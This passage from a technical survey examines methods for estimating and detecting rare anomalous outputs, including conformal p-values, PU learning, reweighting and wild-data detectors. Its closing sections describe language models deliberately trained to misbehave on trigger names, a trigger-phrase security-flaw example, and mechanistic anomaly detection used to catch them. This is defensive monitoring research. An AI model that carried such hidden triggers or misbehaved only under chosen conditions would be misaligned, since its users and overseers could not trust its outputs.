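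A new combination of familiar elements can also look like an anomaly. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures of birds as an example. Its labelled sample has landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but no waterbirds on water, while its unlabelled sample has all four combinations. Among the pictures with water, the unlabelled sample therefore mixes a known class with one that is missing from the labelled sample, as in a search for anomalies. Similarly, a reference sample might contain refusals in English and ordinary answers in French, but no refusals in French.

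Ying and colleagues assume that each combination of bird and background looks the same in both samples, then estimate how common each combination is by matching the distributions. They also know in advance which combination is missing and what it means. An analyst looking for unknown faults does not know this in advance, and would have to read the French refusals to find out that they are harmless.

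### Anomalies in the reference sample

A reference sample may itself contain anomalies that nobody noticed. Suppose a fraction δ of it is anomalous, in the same way as a fraction π of the unlabeled sample. Among outputs that are never anomalous, the ratio of the unlabeled sample to the reference sample is (1 − π)/(1 − δ). If π is at least as large as δ, this is the lowest ratio, and the minimal-share formula gives

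1 − (1 − π)/(1 − δ) = (π − δ)/(1 − δ).

If 2% of the outputs being tested are abnormal and 1% of the baseline outputs are too, the estimated share is about 1%. If the two shares are equal, the samples have the same distribution and the estimate is zero. An analyst who uses last month's logs as the baseline for this month's can therefore detect a rise in misbehaviour, but not misbehaviour at a constant rate.

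The formula can greatly overestimate the anomalous share when the reference sample contains more anomalies than the unlabeled sample. Suppose a fault produces outputs that never occur normally, and a partial repair reduces them from 2% of the reference sample to 1% of the unlabeled sample. The faulty outputs then have the lowest ratio, one half, so the formula gives an anomalous share of 50% instead of 1%.

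For conformal p-values, contamination usually makes detection too cautious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration outputs are anomalous and five of them are among the ten highest-scoring outputs. The cut-off for a false positive rate of 1% lies near the tenth-highest score, but only five of the 950 normal outputs score that high, so the actual rate is about 0.5%. More generally, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that the false positive rate stays below its target as long as anomalies tend to score higher than normal outputs.

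The experiments measured the loss of power on six image datasets at a target false positive rate of 1%. The normal images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the anomalies came from other collections. The table gives power relative to the untouched calibration sample at the same level of contamination.

| Treatment of the calibration sample | False positive rate, 1% contamination | Relative power | False positive rate, 5% contamination | Relative power |
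|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Remove every anomaly (needs the true labels) | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Remove the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 1.66 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest scores and remove the anomalies | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.8% | 1.79 |

Removing the highest scores without checking them also removes unusual but normal images. The remaining sample then varies too little, so new normal images look anomalous and the false positive rate rises above its target. Checking 50 images by hand recovered most of the lost power without this problem. Using only a small clean sample did not work, because with 50 images picked at random the smallest possible p-value is about 2%, so the method could never flag anything at a target of 1%.

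Checking the highest scores helps only if reviewers can recognise the anomalies and many anomalies score highly. Some anomalies may score lower than normal outputs, for example when a faulty model gives unusually bland answers. These anomalies enlarge the calibration sample without adding high scores, which makes p-values too small and can raise the false positive rate above its target.

Even a sample without anomalies can be unrepresentative, for instance if reviewers confirmed mainly easy cases. *SPADE* (Yoon, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) addresses such mismatches between labelled and unlabelled data by training several detectors, each on the labelled normal data and a different part of the unlabelled data. It gives an unlabelled item a provisional label only when all the detectors agree, then trains a classifier using these labels. Across several kinds of mismatch, it improved AUROC over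 earlier methods by up to 10.6% on tabular data and 3.6% on images. Agreement between detectors is less useful when the change is a harmless new task, because all of them may flag its outputs as abnormal.

### Reweighting the reference sample

If only the prompts have changed, the analyst can correct the baseline by giving more weight to reference outputs whose prompts have become more common. Suppose half of the reference prompts ask for code and half for help with writing. Code answers are 75% type A, 20% type B and 5% type C, and writing answers are 45%, 40% and 15%. Together they give the original 60%, 30% and 10%. If writing rises to 60% of prompts, the proportions become 57%, 32% and 11%, as in the opening example.

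The correct weight for each kind of prompt is its current share divided by its share in the reference sample, which is called a density ratio. This is 0.8 for code and 1.2 for writing. With these weights, the reference sample has the new proportions, and the false estimate of 5% falls to zero.

Reweighting can also reveal true anomalies. If 2% of the outputs are anomalous, and these are all of type C and spread evenly over the prompts, the unlabeled sample is 55.9% type A, 31.4% type B and 12.8% type C. The minimal-share formula gives 6.9% with the old baseline and the correct 2% with the weighted one.

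Real prompts don't fall into two groups, so the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. The classifier must not use the answers, because then the weights would make the reference sample match the whole unlabeled sample, including the anomalies, and the estimated share would always be close to zero. The prompt features also have to capture everything that affects normal answers. If questions have become harder and the features record only their topic, a harmless difference between the samples remains after weighting.

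Reweighting fails for prompts that have no counterpart in the reference sample, because their density ratio is infinite. It also works poorly when similar prompts are rare in that sample. If writing rises from 1% to 50% of prompts, each writing answer in the reference sample needs a weight of 50. By a standard measure, the effective sample size, 10,000 reference outputs are then only about as informative as 400 equally weighted ones.

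#### Weighted conformal p-values

Conformal p-values can use the same weights. Instead of counting the calibration outputs that score at least as high as the one under examination, the analyst adds up their weights. Gazin (2024), in *Asymptotics for conformal inference*, gives the formula

p = (M + total weight of calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (M + total weight of all calibration outputs).

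With the ideal weights, the p-value is valid if M is at least as large as the largest possible weight. With a maximum weight of 50 and 10,000 calibration outputs whose average weight is 1, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.5%, compared with 0.01% without weights. Flagging ten of 10,000 outputs, as in the earlier example, requires p-values of at most 0.01%, so a correction that uses large weights can make rare anomalies impossible to flag.

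Gazin also calculates what happens when the weights are wrong. In one example, the calibration scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the scores of new normal outputs follow one with mean 1/3, so the ideal weight for a score x is proportional to exp(−2x). If the analyst uses exp(−2.3x) instead, a nominal false positive rate of 1% becomes about 1.5%, and larger samples don't correct the error.

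If normal scores instead became three times as large, an analyst who ignored the change would have a false positive rate of about 22%. Weighting would not fully solve this problem either, because the ideal weight grows without limit as the score increases, so no finite M is large enough.

#### Localized conformal p-values

Localized methods compare an output mainly with calibration outputs that have similar inputs. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of bicycle rentals, which tend to peak around 8:00 and 18:00. A number of rentals that is normal at 8:00 could be very strange at 3:00. Similarly, an answer in rhyme is normal if the user asked for a poem but not if they asked about tax.

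Their method first estimates how unusual an output's score is among examples with similar inputs. This estimate is not a valid p-value by itself, so the method also computes it for every calibration output and uses the rank of the tested output's estimate among theirs. Because few calibration outputs may have similar enough inputs, the method also uses the unlabeled outputs, with weights intended to correct for any anomalies among them.

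Wu and colleagues tested the method with a target false discovery rate of 20%. They created the anomalies in the bicycle data by increasing some rental counts, and defined the anomalies in the house-price data as the sales that a prediction model fitted worst.

| Method | Bicycles: anomalies found | Bicycles: false discovery rate | Houses: anomalies found | Houses: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
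| Ordinary conformal | 26% | 14.5% | 57% | 15.0% |
| Earlier localized method | 39% | 23.8% | 62% | 16.8% |
| New localized method | 57% | 15.8% | 79% | 15.2% |

The earlier localized method exceeded the target on the bicycle data, which Wu and colleagues link to dependence between observations over time.

The proof that localization controls the false discovery rate assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both samples. It allows normal behaviour to vary from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't cover a change in the mix of prompts. Wu and colleagues report that the rate still stayed below its target under some shifts in the inputs.

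### Estimating a changed mix of tasks

If the analyst doesn't have the prompts, they have to estimate the new mix of tasks from the outputs. Open-set label shift methods do this with a reference sample whose outputs are labeled by task. They treat the new, unlabeled sample as a mixture of the known tasks, in unknown proportions, and one unknown class.

In the example with 2% anomalies of type C, the analyst can find the largest total share of code and writing answers that fits within the unlabeled sample. This is 39.2% code and 58.8% writing, which leaves 2% for the unknown class. The method works here because no mix of the two tasks matches the sample's shares of both type A and type C. A mix that matches the sample's 55.9% type A has only about 11.4% type C, not 12.8%. If the anomalies had the same mix of types as writing answers, the method would count them as writing and estimate the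 anomalous share as zero. If there were three known tasks and each produced a different single type, a change of mix could explain any result.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, remove the ambiguity by restricting how classes can differ. If f0 is the density of one known class and fk is that of any other class, known or unknown, they assume

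fk(x) = f0(x) × exp(ak + bk·φ(x)),

where φ(x) is a list of chosen features and ak and bk are unknown coefficients. Because f0 can have any shape, the model is fairly flexible. It allows the unknown class to overlap with the known ones, and it makes confidence intervals for all the shares possible.

A test of the new method used data about 2,000 mobile phones in four price classes and treated the most expensive class as unknown. That class made up 40% of the unlabeled sample, and the method estimated its share at 41.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE, an earlier method that relies on separable classes, gave a similar estimate of 38.8% for the unknown class but estimated one known class at 36.8% when its true share was 20%. The new method classified 94.5% of the phones correctly, compared with 78.9% for PULSE.

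In simulations with 1,200 items in each sample, where the assumed formula was exactly right, estimates of a 40% unknown share had a typical error of 4 percentage points. The anomalies that matter for AI systems are much rarer than that 40%. The theory also requires the unknown share to be above zero, so the confidence intervals are not designed to test whether there are any anomalies. Without labelled examples of the unknown class, the analyst also can't directly check that the class follows the formula.

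### PU learning when normal outputs change

Some PU methods use a second unlabeled sample, collected at the same time as the reference sample. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) describes an earlier method of this kind for covariate shift. The method compares the old unlabeled sample with the new one, weights each old output by the ratio of the two densities, and then estimates the classifier's errors by subtraction, as in ordinary PU learning. It assumes that an output with given features is as likely to be anomalous now as it was before, and it requires the old data to cover every kind of normal output that occurs now.

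Hammoudeh and Lowd developed methods that allow the labelled class to change in any way. In a search for anomalies, where the labelled class is normal behaviour, the new normal outputs could have nothing in common with the old ones. The anomalies, however, must keep the same distribution, and the analyst must know or estimate the anomalous share of both unlabeled samples. One version has two steps:

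1. Train a PU classifier on the reference sample and the old unlabeled sample. Weight each old unlabeled output by its estimated probability of being anomalous, so that the weighted outputs stand in for a sample of anomalies.
2. Use this substitute sample and the new unlabeled sample to train a second classifier, treating the anomalies as the known class.

This could suit a known kind of fault that persists while users bring new tasks, but not a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that if both classes can change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without further data or assumptions.

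When anomalies are rare, small classifier errors can also distort the substitute sample. Suppose 100 of 10,000 old outputs are anomalous and clearly different from the rest. If the classifier correctly gives each of them a 100% probability of being anomalous but wrongly gives each normal output a 1% probability, the anomalies have a total weight of 100 and the normal outputs have a total weight of 99. Almost half of the substitute anomalies are then normal outputs.

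CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, needs only one unlabeled sample and does not require anomalies to follow a fixed distribution. If changed normal outputs greatly outnumber anomalies, an ordinary classifier trained to tell the unlabeled sample from the reference sample learns mainly about the harmless change. CoLOR instead trains several detectors, each to flag a different fraction of the unlabeled sample while flagging as few reference outputs as possible. It then keeps the detector that flags the most unlabeled outputs among those that flag less than 1% of held-out reference outputs.

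Chaudhari and colleagues compared simplified versions of the two approaches in a mathematical model where the data follow bell curves and there are more features than examples. If the samples are the same size, their theorem covers anomalous shares below about 0.2%. Under the theorem's conditions, the ordinary classifier has an AUROC below 0.5, so it tends to rank harmless changed outputs above true anomalies, while the constrained classifier has an AUROC above 0.9.

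CoLOR was tested on two image datasets with a changed mix of subtypes and on Amazon product reviews with a changed balance of positive and negative opinions. The class to be found was a new type of image or a new product category, and it made up about 7% to 16% of the unlabeled sample on average. CoLOR significantly outperformed existing methods under these shifts. But the limit on flagged reference outputs doesn't prevent false alarms from a harmless new task. If the task doesn't occur in the reference sample, flagging all of its outputs uses none of the permitted 1%.

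### Running the reference model on the same prompts

If a trusted earlier version of the model is still available, the analyst can run it on the current prompts. In the example with code and writing, its answers would have the new proportions of 57%, 32% and 11%, so the false estimate of 5% would disappear without any weighting. The comparison also works for new tasks, because the old model can answer prompts that no reference sample contains.

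If each version answers every prompt once, the analyst can use a simple test. When the two versions behave identically, each answer in a pair is equally likely to have come from either. Suppose a detector flags exactly one of the two answers for 500 prompts. By chance, about 250 of these flags would fall on the new version's answers, with a standard deviation of 11, so a count of 290 would be strong evidence of a difference. The test is valid for any set of prompts, as long as the answers to different prompts are independent.

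A comparison with a baseline cannot show whether a difference is harmful. A deliberate update that makes answers shorter would also produce a clear difference, so some tests allow a set amount of change.

The old model may have the same fault. If both versions insert a security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, their answers contain equal shares of anomalies. This is equivalent to contamination with δ = π, so the estimated share is zero.

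Long conversations are harder to compare because a user's later messages depend on the model's earlier answers. If the analyst gives the old model the first part of a recorded conversation, it has to continue from the new model's answers and may behave differently than it would in a conversation of its own. If the old model starts each conversation afresh, the user's recorded replies may no longer make sense. AI agents that edit files or buy goods raise the same difficulty, because the new model's earlier actions have already changed the situation in which the old model would have to act.

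## Experiments on standard datasets with known answers

To test these methods, researchers usually take a fully labeled dataset. They treat one class as normal, put part of it in the reference sample, and mix the rest with items from another class to make the unlabeled sample. They run the method without the mixture's labels, then use those labels to count its mistakes. They also choose what share of the mixture is anomalous, and most have chosen shares far above 1%.

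### Eighteen small datasets

Blanchard and colleagues compared five detectors on 18 standard datasets, averaging results over 100 random splits of each (20 for two datasets). The baseline-only detector used the estimated density of normal items, and the semi-supervised one used the ratio of the two samples' estimated densities. The other three were versions of the hybrid method, in which the number of artificial points was 100%, 50% or 10% of the unlabeled sample's size. The detectors were ranked on each dataset by AUROC, from 1 (highest) to 5 (lowest), and the table gives their average ranks.

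| Anomalous share | Baseline-only | Semi-supervised | Hybrid, 100% | Hybrid, 50% | Hybrid, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.28 | 3.06 |
| 20% | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.72 |
| 50% | 4.28 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

Two average ranks had to differ by more than 1.30 to be significantly different at the 10% level, which is less strict than the usual 5%. At a share of 50%, the semi-supervised detector was significantly better than the baseline-only one. At a share of 10%, the baseline-only detector ranked better, but the difference of 1.17 was not significant. The best hybrid at that share, with a rank of 2.28, was significantly better than the semi-supervised detector but not significantly better than the baseline-only one. At a share of 20%, no two detectors differed significantly.

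Some of the datasets are so small that a 10% share of anomalies leaves very few to learn from. The breast cancer data have 77 test records, and half of them formed the unlabeled sample. Blanchard and colleagues discarded records to reach the intended share, so at 10% the sample would have had about three anomalies. The semi-supervised detector's AUROC was 0.515, close to chance, while the baseline-only detector's was 0.654. The much larger mushroom dataset would still have had more than 100 anomalies at the same share, and the semi-supervised detector scored 0.995 on it, compared with 0.945 for the baseline-only detector.

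The number of features also mattered. In the next table, the baseline-only detector has one AUROC per dataset because it doesn't use the unlabeled sample.

| Dataset | Features | Baseline-only | Semi-supervised, 50% anomalous | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| Heart | 13 | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 |
| Waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 |
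| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 |
| Splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 |
| Sonar | 60 | 0.688 | 0.752 | 0.595 | 0.556 |

On splice and ionosphere, the baseline-only detector did worse than chance, so the anomalies tended to lie where normal items were common. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the assumption that anomalies are evenly spread fails as the number of features grows. Their figures support this. At a share of 10%, the semi-supervised detector had the higher AUROC on seven of the 11 datasets with at least 18 features, and on none of the seven with fewer. But on sonar, which has as many features as splice, the baseline-only detector still did better because the anomalies tended to be improbable under the baseline.

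### Estimating the share with a neural network

Density estimates like these work poorly for images and text, which have far more features. Garg, Wu and colleagues, in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), instead use a neural network to reduce each item to a single score. With normal behaviour as the labelled class, the method has the following steps:

1. Hold back part of each sample, and train a network on the rest to tell reference items from unlabeled ones. A high score means that an item looks like a reference item.
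2. For each possible cut-off, calculate the fraction of held-back unlabeled items that score above it, and divide by the same fraction for held-back reference items.
3. Choose the cut-off at which this ratio plus a margin for sampling error is smallest. The ratio at that cut-off is the estimate of the normal share.
4. Remove that share of the unlabeled training items, starting with the highest scores, since these are probably normal.
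5. Train the network for one more pass through the data, with the reference items as one class and the remaining unlabeled items as the other.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the training error stops falling.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the minimal-share formula, but search only among groups of top-scoring items. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is exact if no anomalies score above the chosen cut-off. Garg and colleagues call this condition a pure top bin, and the group then amounts to an anchor set found using the network. A higher cut-off usually makes the group purer but smaller, so the margin in step 3 keeps the method from choosing a tiny group whose ratio is low by chance.

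Steps 4 and 5 deal with memorisation. A large network trained to tell the two samples apart eventually memorises every unlabeled item, even the normal ones, and gives them all low scores. Once the likely normal items are removed, training no longer pushes the network to do this. The first estimates of the normal share are often close to 100%, which would remove nearly everything, so the network first trains without any removal (for 100 passes in the main experiments).

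The main tests used an anomalous share of 50%. In the CIFAR-10 photographs, the first five classes together formed the labelled class and the other five served as the anomalies. The film reviews came from IMDb, with favourable reviews as the labelled class. The table gives the average error of the estimated share in percentage points. "Without removal" means steps 1 to 3 alone, with training stopped at the best moment according to the true labels, which an analyst could not do. The kernel method is a version of the one by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

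| Data | Full method | Without removal | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 2.6 | 9.1 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, cats against dogs | 7.8 | 17.6 | 33.1 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews | 0.8 | 1.1 | not tested |

The full method also classified new images well. On the first CIFAR-10 task, it got 82.7% of them right without being given the share. Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative method reached 77.2% with the true share supplied. A network trained on the same images with all their labels reached 86.9%, according to an appendix to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*.

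These results depend on a suitable network. With a simple fully connected network on the same CIFAR-10 task, the full method's error was 22.5 percentage points, compared with 17.7 without removal. In another test, the classes overlapped, with digits 0–7 in the labelled class and 3–9 in the other, and the error was only 3.5 points. But digits 0, 1 and 2 still occurred only in the labelled class, so irreducibility held. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when anomalies can look like any kind of normal item.

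Garg and colleagues also varied the labelled class's share of the unlabeled sample. For CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, they left out settings where this class was the majority, because every method gave trivial estimates and trivial accuracy there. Those settings are the relevant ones for a search for rare misbehaviour, where most outputs resemble the baseline.

Sampling error alone would make a small share hard to estimate. Suppose almost all items are normal, the top group contains 30% of the normal items, and each held-back sample has 10,000 items. The ratio then varies by about 2 percentage points by chance, so an analyst could not tell a share of 1% from zero. Reducing the variation to 0.2 points would take about 1.2 million items in each sample. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 2,500 held-back unlabeled images.

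### Filtering wild data by gradients

Researchers who study image classifiers have a similar problem. A deployed classifier that was trained on animals and vehicles will also receive pictures of other things, and it should detect that they don't belong to any class it was trained on. In 2022, Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed learning to do this from "wild" data, the unlabeled mixture of images from known and unknown classes that a deployed classifier receives. Their method, WOODS, trains a detector to flag as many wild images as possible while limiting false alarms on images from known classes and keeping the classifier accurate.

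Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first pick out likely anomalies and then train a detector on them. Their method, SAL, uses gradients. An image's gradient describes how small changes to each of the network's weights would affect the network's error on that image. The method has the following steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the reference images, whose classes are known.
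2. Average the gradients of the reference images to obtain a reference gradient.
3. Calculate the gradient of each wild image, treating the classifier's own answer as the correct label, and subtract the reference gradient.
4. Find the single direction along which these differences are largest in total, measured by the sum of their squares (the top singular vector).
5. Score each wild image by the square of its difference along that direction. Images that score above a threshold, set for example so that 95% of reference images fall below it, become candidate anomalies.
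6. Train a second classifier to tell reference images from candidates.

Step 4 works if the anomalies dominate the sum, because the direction then points towards them. This becomes harder as they become rarer. To contribute as much to the sum as normal images, anomalies need differences that are typically three times as large at a share of 10%, and about ten times as large at 1%.

Du and colleagues prove a separability guarantee that limits both kinds of error in the filter. With enough data, the filter wrongly picks out only a small fraction of normal images if a classifier can achieve a low error on the normal classes. It misses only a small fraction of anomalies if, in addition, the gradients of the wild data differ enough from those of normal images. As the share of anomalies, π, shrinks, the sampling error in the bound on misses grows at least as fast as 1/π. Keeping the same bound when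 the share falls from 10% to 1% therefore requires at least 100 times as many images in each sample. The number of images required also grows with the number of weights in the network.

In the main experiment, the normal images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the anomalies came from five other collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Anomalies made up 10% of the wild data. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, SAL missed 1.9% of the anomalies on average, compared with 7.8% for WOODS and 42.8% for the best baseline-only detector. (These papers call the miss rate at this threshold "FPR95", because they count an anomaly accepted as normal as a false positive.)

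The task was much harder when the anomalies resembled the normal images. When half the classes of CIFAR-100 were normal and the other half anomalous, SAL missed 29.7% of the anomalies and WOODS missed 41.3%. New kinds of anomaly were also harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, SAL missed 0.9% of texture images when the wild data contained other texture images, but 11.6% when the anomalies in the wild data were a random assortment of pictures.

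Du and colleagues also measured the filter itself at several shares, using textures as the anomalies and CIFAR-100 as the normal data.

| Anomalous share | Anomalies missed by the filter | Normal images picked out | Anomalies missed by the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 5.8% |

If 5% of 10,000 wild images were anomalies, the candidates would include about 315 true anomalies and 295 normal images. These normal images hardly worsened the final detector, so it can evidently learn from a set that is nearly half wrong. If the filter's error rates stayed the same at a share of 1%, the candidates would include about 63 anomalies and 307 normal images, so five out of six would be wrong. The final detector was less stable with other anomalies. For scenes, its miss rate rose from 1.3% at a share of 50% to 6.2% at 5%.

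### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a deliberately wrong label instead of gradients. It labels every wild image as belonging to one extra class and trains a network on these images together with the reference images. The network easily learns this label for the anomalies, where it is correct, but its error stays high on the normal wild images because they look like reference images with other labels. LoD averages each wild image's error over training and divides the images into two groups with a standard clustering method, so it doesn't need a threshold.

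When anomalies from other datasets made up 10% of the wild data, LoD missed 1.6% of them at the usual threshold, slightly fewer than SAL. Geng and colleagues considered such tests too easy, so they also drew normal images and anomalies from different classes of the same dataset. In these tests, LoD missed 13.4% of the anomalies on average, SAL 19.2% and WOODS 37.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of these datasets, LoD missed 47.6% and SAL 48.4%. The clustering step always produces two groups, so it would pick out candidate anomalies even if the wild data contained none.

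*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients, but takes their median, which a few extreme values affect less than the average. It repeatedly removes the wild images whose absence brings the median gradient of the rest closest to the reference gradient, and treats the removed images as candidate anomalies. In its main tests, anomalies made up 50% of the wild images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it missed 5.4% of anomalies, compared with 6.7% for WOODS. The main comparison leaves out SAL, which missed an average of 1.4% at the same share and with the same five kinds of anomaly, according to Du and colleagues' figures.

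Medix is poorly suited to rare anomalies. Its guarantee on missed anomalies includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), where π is the share of anomalies. This term exceeds 100% whenever π is below one third, which makes the guarantee meaningless. In the experiments, Medix also removed at least 4,000 images at a time. If 25,000 normal images were mixed with 250 anomalies, the first removal would include at least 3,750 normal images.

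*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applied WOODS to a more practical task, recognising plant diseases from photographs. Its wild data mixed normal plant images with anomalies from ImageNet-O, a collection of unrelated pictures. The paper assumed that about half of the wild data was anomalous. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) extends work with wild data to text through HaloScope, which uses unlabeled outputs of language models to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

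### The shares tested

| Experiments | Labelled class | Anomalous shares |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Normal items | 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% |
| Garg and colleagues | One of two classes or groups of classes | 50% in the main results |
| Du and colleagues | Normal images, with their classes | 5% to 100% |
| Geng and colleagues | Normal images, with their classes | 10%, 50%, 90% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Normal images, with their classes | 50% in the main results |
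| *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* | Normal plant images, with their classes | About 50% |

The smallest nonzero share of anomalies in these experiments is 5%, so none of them tests an anomalous minority of 1% or less. Marandon and colleagues' tests of AdaDetect used 10% or more. Blanchard and colleagues discarded normal items from their "web" dataset to raise the anomalous share from 3% to 10%.

Extrapolating to a 1% share of anomalies is risky because the two methods show different trends. On splice, the semi-supervised detector's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.630 as the share dropped from 50% to 10%, while SAL's miss rate on textures barely changed between 50% and 5%. SAL had the easier task, since textures look very different from photographs of animals and vehicles. It also had thousands of normal images with class labels, so it could learn what normal images look like before using any wild data.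 Subtle faults in a language model's answers may be more like splice, where anomalies lie among the normal items.

Even a detector with SAL's results would raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare. A detector that misses 2% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal images has a false discovery rate of about 31% when 10% of the images are anomalous and 83% when 1% are. Researchers could test these methods at a 1% share without new data by mixing the same 25,000 normal images with about 250 anomalies.

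## Experiments on language models with planted abnormal behaviour

In the image experiments, the anomalies were pictures from other classes or collections. With language models, researchers can plant anomalies by training a model to misbehave under a condition they choose. They then know which outputs are abnormal and can look for signs of the misbehaviour inside the model as well as in its text.

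### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that a model produced for an unusual internal reason, even if the output looks ordinary. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an article from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In the article's main example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. It normally predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is about to replace the diamond with a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, and nobody could tell from the picture alone.

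ARC distinguishes this from ordinary outlier detection because a model may process a very strange input normally or an ordinary-looking input abnormally. The baseline distribution therefore has to describe how the model processes trusted examples, not the examples themselves.

The original plan was to find a formal explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted set and check whether it also covers a new output. ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation, so experimenters have used statistical substitutes.

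### Quirky language models

A "quirky" model, like those of Johnston and colleagues, follows a faulty rule when certain names appear in the prompt. In the addition task, the model reads a statement such as 12 + 14 = 36, followed by a name, and must answer true or false. For Alice it should answer correctly. For Bob it should add one to the first digit of the real sum, so it accepts 36 and rejects 26. Other tasks cover city populations, the sentiment of texts and school science.

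In the original version, Alice was the only name in the normal examples, so a detector could succeed just by flagging every example without her name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for correct answers and 16 for faulty ones. Their trusted set contained questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the correct-answer names. The test set contained different questions from the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind. Similarly, in practice people can check easy answers but may need the detector for hard ones. With Mahalanobis distance on the Mistral model, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

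The experiments used two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the baseline-only detectors, Johnston and colleagues recorded each layer's activations on the trusted set and measured how far each test answer's activations were from them, for example by Mahalanobis distance.

A score called quantum entropy was the best of the detectors that used the unlabeled test answers as well as the trusted data. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data have the same spread in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test data spread out most. An answer's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction.

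Suppose there are 100 directions, and anomalies differ from normal answers only by a shift of three standard deviations in one of them. Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 100, which hides most of the shift, so its AUROC would be about 0.67, compared with about 0.97 for distance along the shifted direction alone.

This works only if there are enough anomalies to reveal the direction. If half the test answers are anomalous, the variance along the shifted direction is 3.25 times normal. If 1% are, it is only 1.09 times normal, which is less than the variance of about 1.2 times normal that chance alone would produce along some direction in a sample of 10,000 answers. Anomalies were not rare in Johnston and colleagues' test data.

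Quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. The local outlier factor, another baseline-only score, compares how crowded the trusted data are around an answer with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. It did somewhat better than Mahalanobis distance. The table gives results by task for quantum entropy and the local outlier factor. An asterisk means the model had not properly learned the faulty rule.

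| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 0.999* | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
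| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.488 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.622* | 0.583* |
| Logical inference | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.571* | 0.558* |
| School science (SciQ) | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.386* | 0.572* |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.762 |

Arithmetic was easy for both detectors. Llama's averages are low partly because they include three tasks on which it had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. Without those tasks, its averages would be about 0.90 and 0.84. But on city populations, both detectors were close to chance even though Llama had learned the faulty rule.

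Using the unlabeled answers did not always help. One detector fitted a Gaussian to the trusted answers and another to the unlabeled test answers, then compared each answer's probability under the two. This is a simple way to estimate the ratio that gives the ideal ranking. The detector averaged 0.828 on Mistral, below the local outlier factor's 0.846. The data had too many dimensions for the small samples, so Johnston and colleagues had to simplify the data before fitting the Gaussians.

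In two tasks, the correct answers unintentionally differed between the trusted and test questions. In SciQ, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. When nearly all the trusted answers are "true", a detector may treat a correct "false" as abnormal. This may be why the two-Gaussian detector scored only 0.396 on Mistral, ranking normal answers as more suspicious than faulty ones. The city populations task had a similar reversal, yet detection on Mistral was nearly perfect, so a reversal does not always prevent detection.

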